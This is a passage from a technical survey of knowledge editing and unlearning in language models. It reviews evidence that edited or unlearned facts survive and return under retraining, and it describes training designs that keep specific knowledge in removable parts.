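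In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) ran the cleanest test of what else changes with a fact. They trained a six-block transformer with 31 million weights entirely on invented facts in an invented vocabulary, so they knew everything it had been taught. In one version, two attributes of each subject always matched. When ROME changed a subject's first attribute, the second changed with it in only 90% of cases. When full fine-tuning overwrote the first attribute for every subject, the second barely changed.

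Another version had facts of the form "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". Changing Mary's employer almost never changed her town. The town is better described as a second fact that survived than as the gist of the edited one, because the training data had stated it directly and the model had apparently memorised it rather than inferring it from her employer. Patching also produced no evidence that different kinds of fact were in different layers. In the version with matching attributes, training any one block was enough to change a single fact.

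Deleting a fact does no good if the model can still infer it from other facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) therefore looks for chains of facts from which the target can be inferred, and counts a chain as broken when the model no longer gives every fact in it. It also tests 30 nearby facts for damage. Some harm to neighbouring facts is unavoidable with this approach, because breaking a chain means removing a fact that nobody asked to remove.

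### Edited models that go back to the old answer

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit *superficial* if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but returns to the old one in certain contexts. They tested seven editing methods on Llama 3 8B. With AlphaEdit, one of the newer methods, the model gave the new answer to every plain prompt but returned to the old answer 73% of the time in one kind of context. The rate was 70% with PMET and 55% with ROME.

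These percentages don't apply to edits in general, because Xie and colleagues built their test set from cases that met the definition of superficial editing. All of their contexts also mentioned the old answer, so a model that had lost the fact might still repeat a name it had just read. The obvious control would be to test a model that never knew the fact.

Inside the edited models, the context weakened the new answer in the early layers, at the last token of the subject, but did not make the old one prominent there. The old answer appeared in the late layers, where a few attention heads added it to the residual stream at the final token. With ROME, switching off the most active heads lowered the average probability of the old answer from 57% to 36%, while that of the new answer rose only from 16% to 21%. These results fit the two routes to a fact found by weight grafting, since an edit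 to one can leave the other open. They don't confirm that explanation, because heads that merely copied a name from the context could produce the same results.

The researchers saw similar late attention heads in models that had supposedly unlearned a fact. They suggest that modifying late attention might help, but they haven't developed a way to do it.

### The logic of a relearning test

A relearning test looks for surviving knowledge by changing the weights, not by trying more prompts.

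Suppose a model knows two unrelated, invented facts: the painter Ilse Marnow was born in 1931, and the Ostrel lighthouse opened in 1908. After unlearning, it gives neither date. An experimenter retrains it on Marnow's date alone and then asks about the lighthouse. If the model answers 1908, the date must have survived in the weights, because the retraining text didn't mention lighthouses. The unlearning had presumably taught the model to withhold such answers, and retraining on one fact undid that for both.

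Retraining on the lighthouse date itself would prove little, because it could teach the model the fact again. The test also needs a control, a model that never learned either fact. After the same retraining, the control should answer correctly about Marnow but do no better than chance on the lighthouse.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal through the same idea. Let $Y$ be the true answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The information is gone if

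$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Had the lighthouse opened in 1909, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. This is the standard that separates removal from suppression, but nobody can compute it for a large model. The relearning test is a practical substitute.

### What came back

Deeb and Roger unlearned sets of facts from Llama 3 8B, retrained it on four fifths of each set and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that give little information about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. Two of their three unlearning methods clearly lowered the model's scores before retraining. They report the *recovery rate*, which is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining,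 the rate was at least 88% with every method when unlearning did little harm to other abilities. Much of the knowledge often came back even after unlearning strong enough to damage the model badly.

The recovery rate slightly overstates the attacker's success because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 80% and the unlearned one 70.4%, the rate is 88%. With four options per question, guessing alone gives 25%, so the unlearned model has recovered 83% of the original's above-chance accuracy.

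Results were different for facts learned through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for invented people and then applied three unlearning methods. After retraining, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the methods. A model that had never seen the birth years reached up to 31% accuracy after the same retraining, so the retraining seems to have recovered little or nothing. This agrees with the quick collapse of fine-tuned knowledge that Chew and colleagues saw. Benchmarks built on invented, fine-tuned facts are very common, so they probably make unlearning look more effective than it is.

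Another experiment by Deeb and Roger bears directly on the depth hypothesis. They taught the model the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of those years by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned years fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on the years they wanted to keep was 82%. Judged by the model's outputs, this late-layer edit was fairly successful, but it left the first half of the network unchanged. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned years back to 83%.

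When the same kind of unlearning could change every layer, the birth years mostly stayed lost. But the retain sets also differed, so confining unlearning to late layers may not be the only reason removal failed. In the second experiment, the model had to keep other people's birth years, which may have pushed it towards hiding individual answers.

Deeb and Roger point out that their test could miss facts if an unlearning method hid each one in a different part of the network, because retraining on some might not uncover the others. The test also needs facts that don't imply one another, so it doesn't easily apply to a skill such as programming.

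### Unlearning evaluations since 2024

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) also found that unlearning was easy to undo. Simple changes to the prompt could raise accuracy on unlearned material more than tenfold, and training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance. Results in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) were more encouraging, at least for reworded questions. Rewording rarely brought the knowledge back, and scores stayed within 4 percentage points of those on the original questions.

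Testing with images shows how much a narrow test can miss. Chew and colleagues compared nine unlearning methods on new questions about real people, places and things, asked with a picture or in text alone. The table gives the percentage of one type of question that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered correctly before unlearning and after three of the methods.

| Method | To forget, with picture | To forget, text only | To keep, with picture | To keep, text only |
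|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 79.9 | 72.3 | 80.0 |
| RMU | 4.5 | 74.1 | 65.7 | 75.9 |
| SCRUB | 19.2 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 80.0 |
| GADiff | 4.3 | 0.0 | 48.5 | 69.3 |

After RMU, which scrambles activations in some layers, the model could no longer answer when shown a picture, but it answered nearly as well as before when the question came in words. GADiff, which raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, stopped the model from answering in both cases but did much more damage. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about six methods for text, which tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to be too destructive. Rankings can also change with the learning rate. RMU clearly beat KL Min, another unlearning method, at one rate and lost to it by a wide margin at another.

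Relearning tests are now harder to pass because the retraining data no longer has to include any unlearned material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) unlearned facts about invented authors and then fine-tuned the model on harmless text. Sentences of the same form about other people restored more of the unlearned facts than sentences of a different form about the same people. The unlearning had apparently affected a type of sentence rather than the facts. When Yoon and colleagues varied the wording of the forget set before unlearning, fine-tuning restored less. Earlier work had suggested that text on the same topic restores the most, but it had given that text more training steps. With equal steps, most of that advantage disappeared.

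Some recovery would happen even after perfect removal if the new training supplied the missing information. *What should we forget?* (2025) demonstrates this in a simulation of consolidation. Completely deleting a third of the entries in a memory store cut accuracy on them from 95% to chance level, 50%, but further experience brought it back to 94%. A relearning test therefore needs a comparison with a model that lacks the knowledge and is trained on the same data.

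*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) makes this comparison by giving the same harmless fine-tuning to a model retrained without the unwanted facts. It uses knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent facts as relations between vectors and take little compute to retrain. With language models, retraining is practical only in small experiments. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made such a comparison with Llama 2, using facts about invented authors. Its method resisted relearning better than three older ones but not as well as a model retrained without the data. The test trained the models again on the forget set itself, so it measured how fast knowledge returned, not whether facts left out of that training came back.

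### Why a narrow change is easily undone

It is odd that unrelated text can reverse unlearning, since nothing in such text rewards the model for the old answers. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, from 2026, offers a possible explanation. It fine-tuned Pythia-70M on narrow data, then returned to ordinary pretraining text and tracked how each step $\delta$ changed the loss on the fine-tuned material:

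$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of that loss and $H$ is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The first term is positive if the new training directly opposes the fine-tuning. The second term can be large even without this conflict if the loss curves sharply along the step.

The second term mattered more when the fine-tuning data contained more narrow examples and less ordinary text. Curvature also rose specifically along the direction in which later training moved the weights. After narrow fine-tuning, almost any further training would therefore increase the loss sharply.

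Unlearning is usually a narrow fine-tuning too, so the forgetting it produces may be just as fragile. That would explain why it is easy to remove recently added facts and to restore recently removed ones. Extending the result to unlearning is a guess, because the experiments used one very small model and studied only fine-tuned behaviour. The similar sentences used by Yoon and colleagues probably work through the first term, since training on them produces gradients that point in much the same direction as training on the unlearned facts. Mixing in ordinary data is known to make fine-tuning last longer, but it can't fully prevent unlearned facts from returning, because the methods that Deeb and Roger tested already trained on retained text and the pretrained facts still came back.

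## Training a network to keep specific knowledge in removable parts

Ordinary training does nothing to keep unwanted facts apart from everything else, which may be why they are so hard to remove afterwards. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) similarly argues that the way models are organised doesn't lend itself to surgical removal. Since 2023, several groups have therefore changed the training so that specific knowledge collects in parts that developers can later delete. This works surprisingly well in small models, and with one version, the resulting model resists relearning the deleted material about as strongly as a model that never saw it. But these methods mostly delete whole categories at once, and developers have to sort the training data first.

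### Neurons reserved for single examples

Maini and colleagues found that the wrong labels an image classifier has memorized depend on a few neurons scattered across its layers. They then tried to choose those neurons in advance, using a method called *example-tied dropout*.

1. In every layer, a fixed share of the neurons stays on for all training examples.
2. Each example also gets a small set of the remaining neurons, which are on only when that example comes up.
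3. After training, the experimenter deletes all the neurons from step 2.

They trained ResNet-9 this way on three sets of pictures with 10% wrong labels. The table gives percentages before and after the deletion.

| Pictures | Wrong labels reproduced | Correctly labelled training pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3 → 3.1 | 99.9 → 90.8 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| House numbers | 99.6 → 1.4 | 99.9 → 95.8 | 89.5 → 89.6 |
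| Handwritten digits | 100 → 0.1 | 100 → 99.2 | 99.0 → 99.3 |

The 3.1% left on CIFAR-10 is close to what chance would produce. After the deletion, the network gets 17.3% of new pictures wrong. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the network would give any particular wrong label about 1.9% of the time without having memorised it.

The deletion also made the network misclassify about 9% of the correctly labelled pictures. Most of these were ambiguous, mislabelled in the original dataset, or so unusual that the network could only get them right by memorising them. So the method removes true specific knowledge along with false, which is unavoidable when nothing in the training indicates which labels are wrong.

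The separation is also incomplete. A network with no memory of particular pictures should do about equally well on training pictures and new ones, but this one still scored 90.8% on the training pictures and 82.7% on the new ones, so the shared neurons must have memorised something too. They memorised more when they made up more of each layer. As their share rose from 10% to 60%, the wrong labels that survived the deletion rose from 2.8% to 6.9%, though accuracy on the correctly labelled pictures also rose, from 86.9% to 95.0%.

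### Sinks for repeated passages

Memorised passages are harder to separate from general knowledge than memorised wrong labels, because a model recites passages partly through its general language ability. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained a small language model on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 stories repeated 128 times each. When they tried to prune out the memorised text after training, ordinary stories were harder than strings of random tokens to remove without damaging the model.

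The first remedy let repeated stories update only one group of neurons, while all other text updated only the remaining neurons. The model learned more slowly than usual, and deleting the first group still hurt its performance, because the remaining neurons had always been trained with that group's output present.

Memorisation sinks work more like example-tied dropout. In each MLP layer, 70% of the neurons are shared and learn from every passage. The other 30% are *sinks*. Each passage has an identification number that selects 30% of the sinks, and those same sinks switch on every time the passage comes up.

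The shared neurons can memorise a passage, but training on other text repeatedly erases some of what they learned, while the sinks are better protected. A small calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a passage is fully memorised when the shared neurons and its sinks together supply an amount of 1. On each visit to the passage, each group gains a quarter of whatever is still missing. Between visits, the shared neurons lose half of what they hold and the sinks lose nothing. After two visits and the training that follows them, the shared neurons hold 0.14 and the sinks 0.41. After ten, the shared neurons hold 0.03 and the sinks 0.88. Once the sinks supply nearly everything, the shared neurons have little to relearn. This fits the strange result that, late in training, the shared neurons on their own got worse at predicting the repeated stories.

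In the small model, deleting the sinks raised the loss on the repeated stories from almost zero to about two thirds of the loss in a model that had not memorised them. The loss on new stories was about the same as after ordinary training. Ghosal and colleagues also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, on 1 and 2 billion tokens of mostly general text. In these models, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories, again with little or no harm to general performance. They leave resistance to deliberate extraction for future work.

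Sinks are also poorly suited to deleting a single passage. Each passage uses 30% of them, so if the passages' sets of sinks are independent, deleting one passage's sinks also removes about 30% of every other passage's.

### Routing a topic to its own weights

If the aim is to remove a subject and not every memorised item, the developer can mark the relevant text and control which weights learn from it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by replacing an activation $a$ during training with

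$$m\,a+(1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a)$$

where $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but lets no gradient through. The output is $a$ whatever the mask $m$ is, so the model computes as usual. With $m=1$ the activation passes the gradient back, and with $m=0$ it blocks it.

Routing a few tokens can also affect related ones. In a model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream, but "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. Once the chosen region contains useful features, the model also uses them for related text. This reduces the errors on that text, which weakens the training pressure to learn the same features elsewhere.

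They then routed 20 virology tokens, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the damage was not selective. A short repair on web text made it more selective. After that repair and up to 20 steps of retraining on two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on biology and 0.03 higher on web text. This means the model typically gave the right token 17% less probability on biology and 3% less on web text. However, retraining on only two texts is a very mild test of whether the model can relearn what was removed.

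Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and tested it more rigorously. Their version, *selective gradient masking*, reserves one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and chose biology as the subject to remove.

- Articles labelled as biology update only the reserved parts.
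- For a tenth of the other articles, training switches the reserved parts off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- All remaining articles update the whole model, because some of them may contain unlabelled biology.

The second rule probably prevents much of the mutual dependence that Ghosal and colleagues saw. After training, the experimenters set the reserved weights to zero. The resulting model had as much general knowledge as one trained with about 5% less compute.

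Resistance to relearning was measured by fine-tuning each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model. This took 13 million tokens of biology text after unlearning with RMU and 92 million after selective gradient masking. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without the biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles needed 92 million.

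By this measure, deleting the reserved parts worked about as well as never training the model on the articles. Part of the advantage may come from the model being slightly worse in general, since in the later stages it relearned at the same rate as a filtered model that had stopped training early. The test covers only the subject as a whole, so nobody yet knows how well the method protects a single fact.

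Mislabelled text does little harm to the removal. Shilov and colleagues trained another model, with 64 million weights, on stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. When they left 144 million tokens of the Spanish text unlabelled, a fifth of the total, the model ended up as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million Spanish tokens. This leakage was smaller in larger models, at least between 8 and 64 million weights.

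*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that gives each sensitive subject its own module. Developers can switch modules on or off depending on how far they trust the user, so one training run produces several versions of a model. AE Studio, the company behind most of the work, reports that one such model approximates several models trained on separately filtered data, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in its production models.

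Training can make a model slower to learn a subject than a model that was never taught it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the ordinary training data and added steps that raised the loss on medical knowledge. At 1 billion weights, this model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone did. The model trained with filtering alone had also missed the medical texts, so the added steps must have made medicine harder to learn rather than removed more knowledge. Slower relearning therefore doesn't always mean that more knowledge is gone.

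### Facts in a lookup memory

Other designers separate facts mainly for efficiency. In the Apple project *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues combined a small model that is always active with a large bank of extra MLP neurons. They sorted 3.2 billion documents by topic into 16 groups, divided each group into 16 again, and so on for four levels. Each group can have its own block of neurons. For a question about chemistry, the system fetches the blocks along one branch of this tree and leaves the rest in storage.

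A model with 160 million weights, plus 18 million fetched from a bank of 4.6 billion, scored 40.3% on tests that need specific knowledge. It scored 35.7% when 18 million general-purpose weights replaced the fetched ones. The benefit was greatest for rare facts. Fetched weights raised the accuracy of a model with 1.4 billion weights from 17% to 83% on the atomic numbers of the elements that appear least often in the training text.

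In a version with 410 million weights outside the bank, blocking the most relevant sixteenth of the bank cut accuracy on atomic numbers from 70% to 20%. Pouransari and colleagues present this as a preliminary sign that owners could delete or restrict particular data. The method is still imprecise. The blocked part held about 800 million of the bank's 12.7 billion weights. The bank's finest level had 4,096 groups, so even the smallest block served nearly 800,000 documents on average.

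Facts can also remain outside the bank. The best results came from training the small model alone on the full data first and adding the memories later. During the second stage, the small model's score on specific knowledge without the fetched memories rose slightly, from 34.1% to 35.7%, so adding the bank did not remove the facts the model had already learned.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's Engram, which looks up phrases instead of topics. The last two or three tokens determine which rows of a large table the model reads. A gate then compares the retrieved vector with the residual stream and adds more of the vector when the two match closely. The paper's main model has 30 layers and does lookups at layers 2 and 15. The table holds 5.7 billion of the model's 26.7 billion weights.

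The design is based on the observation that ordinary models use several early layers to recognize a fixed phrase. When such a model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales", the vector at "Wales" stands for a country in layers 1 to 3, for a royal title in layers 4 and 5, and for Diana herself only in layer 6. A table can supply a fixed phrase in one step. In Engram, the activations at layer 5 were most similar to those at about layer 12 of a model of equal size without the table. Similar activations don't prove that the layers do the same work, but Engram's predictions also approached their final form in earlier layers. In a smaller model with 12 layers, a single lookup worked best at layer 2 and less well the deeper it was placed.

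This fits poorly with the depth hypothesis, because recognising a fixed name is specific knowledge, and early layers seem to use much of their computation on it. Engram's gains were also largely in abilities other than factual recall. It beat the comparison model by 5.0 points on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but by only 1.9 on TriviaQA.

When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off after training, the model kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA, but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge, but warn that the rest of the model never trained without it, so switching it off may cause some errors unrelated to lost knowledge. Like causal tracing results, this result could also mean that the table only helps identify names, while later layers supply the facts about them.

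### Two stores, or one

Gradient descent trains both kinds of storage in these designs, the lookup tables and the rest of the network, over many exposures. Neither works like the hippocampus, and there is no replay between them as there is in complementary learning systems theory. A model without its table loses facts but can still use text in its prompt, so its deficit resembles semantic dementia more than amnesia.

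Memorisation sinks come a little closer, since each passage has its own partly separate set of neurons, while the shared neurons learn what many passages have in common. But both groups learn at the same time, and no knowledge moves between them afterwards.

A network may not need a second store to hold both kinds of knowledge. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study this in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, where each input is a random vector of $d$ numbers. Most training labels follow a simple rule, +1 on one side of a flat boundary and −1 on the other. The rest, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total, are "facts" labeled +1 or −1 with equal probability. The training data doesn't mark which labels are facts, and the learner must both recall them and apply the rule to new inputs.

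A linear learner can't do both. If its weights match the rule exactly, it gets half the facts wrong, and fitting the facts better spoils the rule. A more flexible learner can compare an input $x$ with every training example $x_i$ through their similarity $\rho_i=x\cdot x_i/d$, for example with

$$f(x)=\sum_i w_i\left(\mu_1^2\,\rho_i+\mu_\star^2\,\rho_i^2\right)$$

where the sign of $f(x)$ is the answer, training sets the weights $w_i$, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_\star$ fix the balance between the two terms. A new input has a similarity of only about $1/\sqrt d$ to each training example. The squares are around $1/d$, so in high dimensions the second terms all but vanish from the sum and the first ones apply the rule. A training example, however, has a similarity of 1 to itself, so it also gets a private contribution of $\mu_\star^2 w_i$, which can store an exception.

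For one common way of training, the best balance is

$$\frac{\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2}=\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1$$

This is 0.94 when 10% of the labels are facts and 5.3 when half are, so more facts call for a larger second term. At the best balance, the learner recalls every fact and still applies the rule as well as any learner of this type. In one case with 10% facts, it got 20.8% of new inputs wrong, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. The gap widens with more data, because these learners need four times as many examples to halve their error, while the best method needs twice as many.

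One store can therefore hold both rules and facts with little loss, at least in this simple setting. Farné and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off with real photographs, using cats and dogs for the rule and randomly labelled cars for the facts. The trade-off was considerably weaker in deeper networks that learned their own features.

A model can hold both the rule and the facts without the facts being removable. Deleting the formula's second term for one example would barely affect the rule, although the first term would keep a trace of the fact. But this is possible only because the formula, unlike a transformer, has a separate weight for every training example, which amounts to keeping the training set.

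### What the developer has to know in advance

Example-tied dropout and memorisation sinks can be used without knowing which items are harmful, but they must recognise an item each time it appears. With memorisation sinks, all copies of a passage need the same identification number. Ghosal and colleagues found that the method tolerated errors in about 10% of these numbers but worked much worse at 50%. Matching copies on the web could take substantial work, because they differ in a headline or a few words.

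Routing requires a developer to name the subject and label at least some of the text about it. A developer who can do that could instead filter that text out of the training data. Isolating the knowledge is worth the extra work when the labels are incomplete, or when only some users should have the knowledge. With perfect labels, filtering resisted retraining better than gradient routing in the small models that Cloud and colleagues tested.

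Lookup memories let developers postpone part of the decision about what to remove. Apple's system sorts documents by topic, so developers don't need to know in advance what anyone will want to delete, and they can identify the rows that Engram reads for a given name at any time. But many phrases share the rows of Engram's table, so erasing a name could affect unrelated phrases, and the person may still be identifiable from a job title or an address.

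Requests to delete personal data usually arrive after training, from people whose data the developer had no reason to put in a separate module. Training a model with a removable module for virology doesn't make it any easier to remove one person's phone number later.
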